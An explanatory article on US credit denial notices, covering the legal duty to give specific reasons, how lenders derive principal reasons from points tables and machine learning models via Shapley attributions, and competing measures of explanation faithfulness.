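# Simplified explanations of automated decisions: credit denial reasons and their limits as transparency

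## What a credit denial notice must say

When a lender in the United States denies an application for credit, federal law requires it to give the applicant the main reasons, in what regulators call an adverse action notice. Lenders must also send one when they close a customer's account or worsen its terms. The reasons are usually given in up to four short phrases, often from a stock list. They look much the same whether the decision came from a loan officer, a table of points or a machine learning model with many inputs. Lenders, courts and regulators have worked with this requirement since the 1970s, which makes the notice a good case for studying how much a simplified explanation can reveal about an automated decision.

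The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the rules on these notices, publishes model letters that lenders may copy. One of them, the CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022), is for lenders that use credit scoring. After a sentence of thanks and a sentence of regret, it gives four reasons why the applicant did not score well "compared with other applicants". In slightly plainer words, they are:

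- Not enough bank references
- Type of occupation
- Too little experience of using credit
- How many recent inquiries the credit bureau has on record

A credit bureau, or consumer reporting agency, collects records of people's borrowing and repayment and sells reports based on those records. An inquiry is a lender's request to see such a report. The rest of the letter names the bureau that supplied information and states the applicant's rights to get a free copy of the report and to dispute errors in it. It also has blanks for a credit score and ends with a paragraph on the ban on discrimination in lending.

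### Scores, features and passing scores

A credit scoring system gives a number to each item of information about an applicant, such as time at the current address or the count of recent inquiries. These items are called features. Developers set the numbers by studying the repayment records of large groups of past customers. In the simplest systems, the lender looks up the points for each feature in a table, adds them and compares the total with a passing score.

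Suppose a lender approves applications at 200 points and an applicant scores 185. Compared with the maximum score, she lost 25 points for a short time at her address, 20 for recent inquiries and 30 for her occupation. Another 15 points on any one of the three would have got her the loan. No single feature caused the refusal, so the lender needs a rule for choosing which ones to name. The choice is harder with a machine learning model, because the effect of one feature can depend on the values of the others and there may be no table of points to consult.

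The credit score most people know summarises the information in a credit bureau's report. A lender may buy this score and use it as one feature among several in its own scoring system, so an applicant with a good credit score can still be denied, for instance because of income. Some lenders use no scoring at all and have a loan officer read the file and form a judgment. The law calls this a judgmental system.

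An adverse action notice explains the decision on one application. A description of the whole system would cover every applicant and include the features, points and passing score, but the lender need not disclose the points or the passing score in the notice.

### The statute and the regulation

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to ban discrimination in lending on the basis of sex or marital status. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. It also entitled every applicant who suffers "adverse action" to a statement of reasons, which must contain the "specific reasons" for the action. This requirement took effect in March 1977. Adverse action covers a denial or revocation of credit, a change in the terms of an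 existing arrangement, and a refusal to lend substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested. It does not cover a refusal to extend further credit on an existing account to a borrower who is already behind on it.

Two liability provisions strongly influenced the notices. A private lender that breaks the rules owes the applicant any actual damages and, under the 1976 text, up to $10,000 in punitive damages. But a lender that follows an official rule or interpretation in good faith is not liable, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Copying an official form is therefore the cautious choice for a lender, even when its wording doesn't fit the case well.

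The rules are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve Board first wrote and the CFPB now administers. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must either state the reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them within 60 days. It then has 30 days to answer a request. The statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". It is not enough to say that the refusal was based on the lender's internal standards or policies, or that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score. Every applicant rejected by a scoring system failed to reach a qualifying score, so applicants learn nothing about their own case from being told this.

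### What counts as a specific and accurate reason

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on that section, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may name only factors in that system and must include every one that was a principal reason. It must give the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. If a loan officer made the decision, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed in the file. Some lenders score applications first and then send some to a person. Their reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed, or from both stages if the score fell in a grey band between approval and denial and a person made the final decision.

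The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", and most readers will guess what that means. "Type of occupation", on the sample letter, is much harder to interpret, because the applicant learns that the job mattered but not which jobs score better or by how much. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods for picking the principal reasons, both of which compare the applicant's points with other applicants' averages, and it accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results.

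A notice does not have to give a fixed number of reasons. The familiar limit of four comes from a remark in the commentary that more than four "is not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The CFPB cites no study for the figure, and the limit can conflict with the rule against leaving out a principal reason. If six features each lower an applicant's score by about the same number of points, a lender that stops at four has to treat two of them as less than principal. The commentary gives no test for separating principal reasons from the rest.

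Official forms further narrow the wording of reasons. The main checklist in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has 23 ready-made reasons, from "temporary residence" to "bankruptcy", and a line marked "other". A lender that uses the form properly satisfies the duty to state reasons, but ticking the nearest available box is not proper use. For example, a lender that considers bank references but ignores finance company references must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would misdescribe what it considered.

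Many notices contain a second list, which is easy to confuse with the principal reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate statute, requires a lender that used a credit score in refusing an application to disclose the score and the "key factors" that lowered it. The lender must list these in order of their effect on the score, and the statute generally limits them to four, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. Regulation B sets neither a limit nor an order for principal reasons. The CFPB does not accept key factors, which explain the score, as a substitute for principal reasons, which explain the lender's decision. An applicant with a middling score and a very large existing debt might receive key factors about old late payments and a principal reason about obligations in relation to income. Unlike Regulation B, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also binds employers, landlords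 and insurers who act on a consumer report.

### Why Congress required reasons

The Senate committee report on the 1976 amendments gives three purposes for the notice. The first is to deter discrimination. The committee called the duty to give notice "a strong and necessary adjunct" to the ban on discrimination because it thought lenders who know they must explain a refusal would be less inclined to refuse on forbidden grounds. The second is to teach applicants where their credit standing falls short, and the third is to give them a chance to correct decisions based on wrong or inadequate information. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit quoted the passage on these three purposes in *Terry S. Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), and later courts and regulators have relied on it. The committee also expected the notices to improve competition among lenders.

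In the executive branch, the general counsel of the federal Office of Consumer Affairs made much the same case in a memorandum in the White House file on the bill (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, *1976/03/19 HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, 1976). He argued that lenders who have to explain their standards will have an incentive to use only relevant ones. He also thought the reasons would make existing rights over credit reports more useful, since people who know why a lender refused them can better check the record behind the refusal. Critics in Congress had objected to the cost. He replied that nearly all the lenders affected already had to notify applicants whenever a credit report led to a refusal, so adding the reasons would cost next to nothing.

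Each of the three purposes requires something different from a notice. To deter discrimination, a notice must give the true reasons, because only an accuracy requirement prevents a lender that discriminates from writing down some other reason. To help an applicant correct an error, it must identify which record to check. Teaching is the most demanding purpose, since an applicant who wants to qualify next time has to know what to change, in which direction, and roughly by how much. The Senate committee's own example of a useful reason, "short residence in the area", at least gives the direction, but the regulators accept "length of residence", which does not.

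In *Fischl*, a vague reason defeated all three purposes. Terry Fischl, who was 27, owned a home and held two sales jobs, applied in 1980 to borrow $12,000 towards a $15,000 BMW. A New Orleans dealership passed his application to the General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC), which refused with a form letter giving a single reason, "credit references are insufficient". GMAC's credit supervisor had thought his credit history was too short and too thin, with no record of sustained monthly payments as large as the car would require. His credit report also wrongly listed one of his current jobs as a past one, and an account in good standing with the retailer Sears as only an inquiry. GMAC did not disclose in its letter that it had used a credit report.

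The trial court found for GMAC, partly because the phrase it gave as its reason resembled one on the official checklist. The Fifth Circuit reversed, calling the reason "misleading, or at best excessively vague" and noting that a GMAC employee had admitted at trial that it could cover many things. Fischl could not use it to improve his application, correct his record or guard against discrimination. Yet the same judgment quotes, with approval, the Federal Reserve Board's view that lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted. Together, these positions mean that a lender must identify the right factor at the right level of detail, but need not say more.

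### Complex models and the rules since 2022

All of this predates machine learning in lending, and the CFPB addressed the new models in two circulars, which are policy statements to the authorities that enforce consumer finance law. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), covers lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify the specific reasons for a refusal. The CFPB held that the notice duty applies to every credit decision, whatever the technology, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. A lender therefore may not use a model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In an endnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanation methods, which estimate after the decision what drove a model's output, only approximate the model. It added that a lender must be able to validate the approximation, which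 may not be possible for less interpretable models.

The second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), concerns the checklist. Its stock phrases were not written for the unexpected data that some lenders now use, such as records of where a person shops. In one of the CFPB's examples, a model rejects someone because of their profession. "Insufficient projected income" would likely not meet the lender's duty, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because of future earnings. In another, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of the shops they use. "Purchasing history" would likely be too broad, and the notice would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods. The CFPB added that specificity may matter more for unintuitive factors because lenders do not have to explain how a factor is connected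 to the decision.

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both with the date May 12, 2025. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency withdrew them together with more than 50 other documents and gave the same three grounds for all: it now wants guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the compliance burden, it is cutting back its own enforcement, and nobody has a strong claim to rely on non-binding guidance. The agency did not argue that either circular had misread the notice duty, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

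Withdrawing the circulars has a limited legal effect because they created no obligations of their own. Their main conclusions rest on text that remains in Regulation B, its commentary and its appendix, which requires accurate reasons and bars lenders from leaving out a principal reason or ticking the closest box. Lenders and enforcers have lost an official statement that this text applies in full to complex models, along with the worked examples and the warning about unvalidated approximations. The practical effect may be larger. In the Federal Register notice, the CFPB commits to limiting its own enforcement to what statute requires, which leaves more enforcement to other federal regulators, the states and applicants who sue.

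The CFPB made further changes to Regulation B in a final rule issued on April 22, 2026. The regulation's official page, the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, describes three changes. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The Government Accountability Office's review for Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), lists the same three subjects and gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date. Neither source lists adverse action notices among the changes, and the CFPB still includes notification among the topics that Regulation B covers. A separate rule of May 1, 2026 removed denial reasons from the small-business loan data that lenders must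 collect under another part of the regulation.

The removal of the effects test met heavy opposition. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* that the agency received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the agency has gone against 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, the courts and its own predecessors. The change affects how well the notice deters discrimination. An applicant who reads "type of occupation" can still use it as evidence that a lender is hiding intentional discrimination. But if the lender did score occupation, and the scoring unintentionally shuts out far more women than men, the CFPB no longer interprets the Act as prohibiting it.

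## How the principal reasons are chosen

If a lender turns down everyone with a recent bankruptcy, the CFPB requires the notice to name the bankruptcy as the reason. The same applies to other automatic grounds, such as a bad record with the same lender or an applicant who is a minor. A low score has no such single cause, so the lender needs a benchmark to compare the applicant with before it can pick the principal reasons. Ninety points for utilisation, the share of available credit in use, could be good or bad depending on what other people get.

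### Reasons from a points table

The CFPB's commentary describes two methods. In the first, the lender calculates the average points on each factor for applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the passing score. A factor is whatever a reason names, either one feature or a group of related ones. The principal reasons are the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. The second method is the same except that the averages cover all applicants.

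Some lenders use a third method, measuring how far the applicant fell below the maximum points for each factor. The method appears in *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, wrote from discussions with a working group of banks. It is convenient because the lender doesn't have to recalculate anything when it changes its passing score.

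An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A lender scores four factors and approves applicants who score at least 400 points. One applicant scores 350. Each cell in the last three columns shows the benchmark minus her points.

| Factor | Her points | Below the just-approved average | Below the average of all applicants | Below the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 150 | 160 − 150 = 10 | 180 − 150 = **30** | 200 − 150 = 50 |
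| Utilisation | 90 | 110 − 90 = 20 | 115 − 90 = 25 | 150 − 90 = **60** |
| History length | 70 | 100 − 70 = **30** | 80 − 70 = 10 | 110 − 70 = 40 |
| Inquiries | 40 | 35 − 40 = −5 | 38 − 40 = −2 | 50 − 40 = 10 |

The applicant's first reason is length of credit history if the lender compares her with applicants who barely qualified for the loan, payment record if it compares her with everyone who applied, and utilisation if it compares her with a perfect score. All three lists of reasons accurately describe the same 350 points.

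The third method favours factors that carry many points, because an applicant can lose 200 points on payment record but only 50 on inquiries. It can also lead a lender to cite a factor on which the applicant did well. The applicant in the example scored above both averages on inquiries but lost 10 points there, so a list of four reasons would include inquiries. Neither official method would give a lender grounds to cite them.

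With only four factors, the choice of method mostly changes the order of the reasons, and payment record, utilisation and history length would appear on all three lists. In a system with twenty factors and four places on the notice, the choice also determines which factors the applicant is told about. The commentary doesn't explain how to measure whether another method's results are "substantially similar", and in this example the two official methods give different first reasons. A factor can also be listed first even if improving it would not have changed the outcome. Full marks for history length would have raised her score only to 390, which was still too low for approval.

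### Dividing up a machine learning score

A machine learning model for credit typically estimates the probability that an applicant will default within some period, and the lender refuses credit when the estimate is above a threshold. The arithmetic is easier in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default. Raising the probability of default from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 20% (odds of 1 to 4) multiplies the odds by 2.25, which adds 0.81 to the log-odds. Higher log-odds mean a riskier applicant, unlike higher scores in a points table.

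In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the US bank Wells Fargo describe a way to get reasons for a denial from a credit model. The lender first chooses a reference applicant whom the model would approve. It then calculates the difference in log-odds between this applicant and the refused one, and divides that difference among the features. The bank later filed a patent application for the method.

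Some models add up a separate term for each feature. In these models, a feature's share of the gap in scores is the difference between its term for the refused applicant and its term for the reference applicant. A points table is a model of this kind, and the table above shows this calculation.

The difficulty starts when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose the reference applicant has log-odds of −4. Substituting the refused applicant's short history raises the figure to −3.5, and substituting their high utilisation instead raises it to −3. Making both changes raises it to −1, a total difference of 3 to divide between the two features. History adds 0.5 if the lender switches it first, but 2 if the lender switches it after utilisation. Nair and colleagues take the average, 1.25. The same calculation gives utilisation 1.75, and the two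 shares add up to 3.

With more features there are more orders to average over, and the result is the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among the players, and he proved that it is the only rule that meets a certain set of reasonable conditions. One of them is that a player who never changes the result gets nothing. For feature *k* out of *n*, the formula is

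$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all features, and *S* runs through every set of features that leaves out *k*. *v*(*S*) is the model's log-odds for a hybrid applicant with the refused applicant's values for the features in *S* and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The square bracket is the change in log-odds from switching feature *k* to the refused applicant's value when the features in *S* have already been switched. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before *k*. The attributions add up to the difference in log-odds between the two applicants.

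This version, with a fixed reference applicant, is called baseline Shapley. For n features, it runs the model once on each of the 2ⁿ possible hybrids, or 1,024 times for ten features and about a million for twenty. Nair and colleagues consider twenty features about the practical limit for an arbitrary model. Other versions fill in the missing features by averaging over many people, and faster approximations exist for large models.

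According to FinRegLab, banks now often use Shapley values or closely related methods to identify the reasons, and they tend to choose the variant to suit the type of model. Some early adopters instead built a second, simpler model to imitate the complex one and took the reasons from that model. FinRegLab advises against this because practitioners now widely regard such reasons as too inaccurate for a notice.

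### Grouping features into reasons

Hybrid applicants can have combinations of values that no real person could have. Utilisation, for example, is a card balance divided by a credit limit. If the lender switches utilisation alone and leaves the balance and the limit at the reference applicant's values, the three numbers are inconsistent. The model was not trained on such records, so its output for them is unreliable. Nair and colleagues therefore group strongly correlated features and switch them together. The groups with the largest attributions become the principal reasons.

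A demonstration of the procedure uses 50,000 simulated credit card customers, each described by ten features. The model is a neural network, constrained so that, for example, more overdue accounts can never lower the estimated risk. Applicants are denied credit if their estimated probability of default is above 25%. The reference applicant has the 75th-percentile value of each feature and an estimated default probability of 1.6%.

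One refused applicant has an estimate of 29.4%. The length of her credit history accounts for 59% of the difference between her estimate and the reference applicant's. Credit inquiries in the past 12 months account for 31%, and card inquiries in the past 24 months for 6%. These two inquiry features largely overlap, and they account for 36% when changed together. Her principal reasons are a short credit history and too many inquiries. No other group of features accounts for as much as 4%.

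The effect of grouping is clearer for another applicant, at 85.8%. Before grouping, three of the four largest attributions belong to features that record overdue payments in slightly different ways. As a group, these features account for 76% of the difference, and length of history accounts for 30%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because this applicant's balances count slightly in their favour.) In a similar example from FinRegLab, the four largest attributions all concern late card payments. A lender that didn't group them would fill the whole notice with one theme. After grouping, the list also includes utilisation, unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy.

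Grouping also gives the lender some control over the ranking. The more features it groups under one phrase, the larger that phrase's total is likely to be and the higher it will rank. A very broad phrase can therefore rank first but give the applicant little information. FinRegLab reports that banks group features differently, depending on how they interpret the legal requirement to be specific and what they think customers will find useful. It warns that careless grouping can hide how the model works.

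Sources disagree about how to compute the attribution for a group of features. Most banks apparently calculate a value for each feature and add up the values under each reason. FinRegLab considers this valid because Shapley values can be summed. But Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that the sum does not generally equal the Shapley value calculated by switching all the group's features together.

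Adding up the contributions of a group's features can give a different result from treating the group as a single item. Suppose three features add 6 to the log-odds, but only when all three are adverse, and two of them belong to the same group. If the lender scores each feature separately, each gets 2, so the group gets 4 and the third feature gets 2. If the lender treats the group as a single item, the group and the third feature get 3 each. Both methods account for the full difference. For Nair and colleagues' second applicant the gap is small, with 4.55 for the summed overdue features and 4.48 for the group, but it may not be small for other models.

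Finally, the lender has to translate each group into a reason code. Many lenders want the code to say whether a value was too high or too low, even though this isn't required. In some models, both very low and very high use of credit raise the estimated risk. "Credit usage too high" is then false for an applicant whose estimated risk rose because they used too little. Nair and colleagues propose constraining models so that the estimated risk only rises or only falls as a factor increases, wherever experts expect that pattern. FinRegLab notes that where the two-sided pattern is real, the constraint can make predictions worse, and a lender may do better to write separate reasons for the two cases.

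### Choosing the reference applicant

Nair and colleagues' method works with any approved reference applicant, and they do not prescribe one. They describe a common practice of using values at or near the best possible, and suggest that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. They also consider the point on the approval boundary closest to the refused applicant, which shows the smallest change that would have been enough for approval. But the boundary is itself an estimate, and each applicant gets a different comparison, which is harder to explain to customers. Another variant uses the nearest approved point that can be reached by changing only features the applicant can readily influence.

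Their own illustration shows the problem with using a very favourable reference applicant. On the log-odds scale, the applicant at 29.4% missed the threshold by about 0.22, but she is 3.24 away from the reference applicant, almost fifteen times as far. The attributions therefore mostly explain the difference between a marginal approval and an excellent record, which she didn't need to get the card.

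Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* for a reference close to the approval boundary. A notice has to explain why the lender refused an application rather than approving it, so the natural comparison is with the standard for approval. The first of the two official methods makes that comparison. It also serves the notice's educational purpose by showing applicants where they fell short of qualifying. The argument is persuasive, but the official method that uses all applicants is equally lawful. FinRegLab found that many banks choose their references from approved applicants, while some use everyone who applied. Many standard software tools default to a random sample of the data used to build the model, so a lender that wants to use approved applicants has to change the setting.

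A lender can also compare a refused applicant with many reference applicants and average the results, as Sudjianto and Burakov do. They simulate a lender that refuses the riskiest 20% of applicants, and compare each refused applicant with 50 who passed within 0.3 log-odds of the cut-off. For a points table, averaging over all the applicants who just passed would give exactly the same result as the first official method, because the average of the differences in points on each factor equals the difference between the refused applicant's points and the group's average. Averaging is therefore the most direct extension of the official method to models with interactions.

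The reasons also depend on which of the applicants who just passed are used as references. Sudjianto and Burakov chose the 50 references either at random from the narrow band above or by taking the people in the band who most resembled the refused applicant, judged by how often the model's decision trees sorted them into the same final groups. Switching from the first method to the second changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. When they kept the references fixed and replaced the fitted model with the simulation's true risk formula, which removed the model's errors, the leading reason changed for only about 7%. Refitting the model with different software changed it for 3% to 6%.

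The most extreme case found shows how this happens. The applicant had one account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The randomly drawn references also used 53% of their limits on average, but only about half of them had any late payments. Compared with these references, late payments contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76 (other factors counted in the applicant's favour), and card use made a slightly negative contribution. The similar references had all paid late at some point but used only 27% of their limits. Compared with them, card use contributed 1.14 and late payments 0.61.

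Comparing applicants with people who have similar weaknesses in their credit records removes much of the effect of those weaknesses from the explanation. This is sensible if the aim is to show what separated an applicant from similar people who got the loan, but it misleads readers who take the leading reason to be the most serious problem in the record. Neither the Shapley formula nor the commentary specifies which of these the leading reason should show, and an applicant whose notice lists only "utilisation" cannot tell which comparison the lender made.

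Sudjianto and Burakov mainly discuss a different number that a lender might mistake for a reason, the conditional weight of evidence. Credit analysts have long used the ordinary weight of evidence, which measures how much more common a characteristic is among people who defaulted than among those who repaid. The conditional version measures how much the characteristic raises the odds of default once everything else in the applicant's record is known. If people with otherwise the same record default 10% of the time, and the applicant's card use raises the estimate to 20%, the card use contributes 0.81 units of evidence.

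For the applicant with the overdue account, late payments had about twice the conditional weight of evidence that card use had (2.01 against 1.05), whichever references the lender chose. Sudjianto and Burakov state that this measure is not an adverse action reason. It describes how characteristics relate to default in the population, whereas a reason has to explain the score the lender's model produced. A characteristic can be strong evidence of risk and still contribute little to a particular score gap if the people in the comparison have it too.

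### When two factors only matter together

Once the model, groups and reference applicant are settled, the lender still has to decide how to treat joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors. Short history and high utilisation add 4 to the applicant's log-odds, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, so history and utilisation get 2 each. A notice with two reasons would therefore name late payments and inquiries.

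But correcting either history or utilisation would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either of the factors on the notice. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's utilisation wrongly, the notice would give them no reason to check it. The list would omit the two factors whose correction would help this applicant most, even though every attribution is computed correctly. This is a serious weakness of the Shapley ranking if notices are meant to help people find errors and qualify next time.

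There is still a good case for dividing the effect. The four factors together add 9.5 to the log-odds. If the lender attributed 4 to history and 4 to utilisation, it would count the same 4 twice and get a total of 13.5. If principal reasons are the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the score, those shares should add up to the actual total of 9.5.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also fails in some cases. Shanklin and colleagues consider a penalty that applies if either of two factors is adverse. When both are adverse, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking gives both factors zero and the notice might mention neither. Conditional weight of evidence has a similar flaw. If a record contains the same late payment under two headings, deleting either entry loses no information, so each scores zero.

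Setting the either-factor penalty at 4 as well makes the two situations easy to compare.

| | Adds 4 only if both factors are adverse | Adds 4 if either factor is adverse |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each factor | 2 | 2 |
| Reduction from correcting one factor | 4 | 0 |
| Reduction from correcting both factors | 4 | 4 |

The Shapley values are the same in both columns, although an applicant in the first needs to fix only one factor and an applicant in the second needs to fix both. The lender would need the second row to distinguish the two cases, but in the second column that row doesn't show that either factor matters.

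The official rules don't specify how to apportion a joint effect among factors, and there has been no need to, because lenders don't have to state how much each factor contributed. Both methods in the commentary assume that each factor has its own score, which is true of a points table but not of a model with interactions. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using the Shapley ranking needs a further argument for why shares of responsibility should determine what goes on the notice, but they don't propose a replacement rule.

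The omission occurs only when there are more factors than places on the list. A notice with four reasons would name all four factors in the example, but a model with dozens of features creates many more chances for a pair like history and utilisation to be left out. FinRegLab describes a check that would catch some of these cases. The lender replaces the values behind a lower-ranked reason with those of a good applicant and sees whether the score improves more than it does when the same is done for a listed reason. The two-reason notice in the example would fail this check, even though the Shapley calculation behind it is correct. The lender would then have to decide whether a principal reason is one that accounts for a large share of the score or one whose correction would change the score a lot.

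## Whether the stated reasons match the model

Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to describe the factors its model actually scored, however the lender ranks those reasons. Researchers call this faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation represents what the model did with a particular input.

A plausible explanation, meaning one that sounds convincing, is easily mistaken for a faithful one. Suppose a model denies a woman credit mainly because of where she shops, but her notice lists too many recent inquiries as the reason. She believes it because she has applied for five cards in two months. The stated reason is plausible but unfaithful. The true reason might have seemed absurd to her, but the CFPB's commentary still requires the lender to give it.

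Faithfulness also differs from the model's accuracy. If a model wrongly treats a long-settled debt as a sign of risk, a faithful explanation lists the settled debt as a reason, which helps someone find the mistake. A lender can also have a model that predicts default very well but choose the stated reasons with a method that misdescribes the model.

### Measuring faithfulness

Researchers check whether an explanation fits a complex model by changing the input and recording how the output responds, because the model contains no list of reasons to compare with the notice. Shanklin and colleagues compare three measures of this kind, all using a score *s*(*x*) that is higher the more strongly the model supports its decision. For a refusal, the score could be the log-odds of default.

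Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to a list of features, *R*:

$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R})\qquad\qquad\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

In a credit model, *x*ᴿ can be a hybrid applicant with the refused applicant's values for the listed features and the reference applicant's values for everything else. The comprehensiveness formula uses the opposite hybrid, which takes only the listed features from the reference applicant. A good result combines low sufficiency, which means that the listed features alone reproduce most of the score, with high comprehensiveness, which means that the score falls a long way when those features' values are replaced with the reference applicant's.

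Infidelity applies to a full set of attributions, *φ*:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\bigr)^{2}\Bigr]$$

*I* is a change to the applicant's features, drawn at random from a chosen set. The term in square brackets is how much the score actually falls, and *φ*ᵀ*I* is the fall that the attributions predict. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction, so lower is better.

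These measures conflict even in the four-factor example from the previous section. Late payments added 3 to the log-odds, inquiries added 2.5, and the combination of short history and high utilisation added 4, for a total of 9.5. Neither short history nor high utilisation added anything alone. The table compares two possible notices.

| Reasons on the notice | Score if only these are adverse | Sufficiency (low is good) | Score if these are corrected | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
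|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 9.5 − 5.5 = **4** | 4 | 9.5 − 4 = 5.5 |
| Late payments, utilisation | 3 | 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 − 2.5 = **7** |

The notice that names inquiries scores better on sufficiency, while the one that names utilisation scores better on comprehensiveness, even though both calculations are exact and use the same model, applicant and reference.

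Infidelity can even rank the same two explanations differently depending on which changes are used to test them. The Shapley values split the joint effect of history and utilisation into 2 and 2, while an alternative explanation gives each factor the full 4. If the changes correct one factor at a time, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 2 and the alternative has an infidelity of 0. If the only change corrects all four factors at once, the Shapley values predict the fall of 9.5 exactly, so their infidelity is 0, while the alternative predicts 13.5 and has an infidelity of 16.

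### What the word leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can conflict in this way. In their example, one model and one input have three competing sets of attributions, and each measure ranks a different set first. They argue that "faithful" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what the explanation claims, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results.

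A notice that lists late payments and inquiries could mean that the refusal depended on those factors, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they were enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests. Choosing the comparisons means deciding whether to change factors one at a time or together, and which reference applicant supplies the new values. The method of combining results also matters. Attributions that are all exactly double their correct values would score badly on infidelity but perfectly on another published measure, the correlation between predicted and actual changes.

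Shanklin and colleagues argue that measures of faithfulness disagree because each correctly computes a different quantity, so greater precision would not bring them into agreement. They also doubt that the researchers behind these measures have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as people do about fairness. In their view, the researchers all require an explanation to be accurate about the model's behaviour but specify that requirement in different ways. A lender or auditor should therefore look for the measure that suits how the explanation will be used, rather than for a single correct one.

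Part of this conclusion follows from how they chose their cases. They rewrite eight published measures in a common form that admits only measures comparing a model's outputs for different inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must trace the model's internal calculation would reject all eight. The restriction does little harm for credit notices, since the rules concern which factors the lender scored and which of them mattered most. Faithfulness also isn't a matter of taste under this argument, because how well an explanation does is settled once the claim, the comparisons and the method of combining them are fixed. For example, a factor that the model ignores adds nothing to a list's sufficiency or comprehensiveness.

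### Tests of commercial tools

The most direct evidence about credit comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a joint project of FinRegLab and Stanford University that tested explanation tools from technology companies that serve lenders. Five of the seven participating companies supplied reasons for refusals, and the researchers added four versions of free software, for a total of nine tools.

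The researchers built models of credit card default using one of the three national credit bureaus' records on people who had applied for a card between November 2011 and May 2012. The two simple models, each using 44 features, were a small neural network and a logistic regression, which adds up one weighted term per feature, much like a points table. The two complex models, a large collection of decision trees and a bigger neural network, used all 652 features. The researchers then selected 3,000 applicants whose chance of default was above 10% according to the decision-tree model, and treated them as refused. For each applicant and model, the tools had to identify the four features that did most to cause the refusal.

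Six of the nine tools used SHAP, a software package that estimates Shapley values. Four of these picked the features with the largest positive values, those that raised the estimated risk most. The other two ranked the values by size and ignored the sign, so they could list a feature that had counted in the applicant's favour. The remaining three tools used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs for inputs close to the applicant's and takes each feature's importance from the simple model.

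The researchers had no known correct explanations to compare with the tools' output, so they devised two tests. In the nearest neighbour test, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused one on the four named features. If the model would approve those neighbours, something other than the four features must have mattered. In the perturbation test, they moved the named features in a favourable direction where possible and recorded the change in the estimated probability of default. They also ran both tests on randomly chosen features. The table gives the averages.

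| Method of choosing four features | Model | Neighbours the model would approve | Change in default probability | Applicants who fall below the 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | Complex | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | Complex | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Random | Complex | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Largest positive SHAP values | Logistic | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
| LIME | Logistic | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
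| Random | Logistic | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

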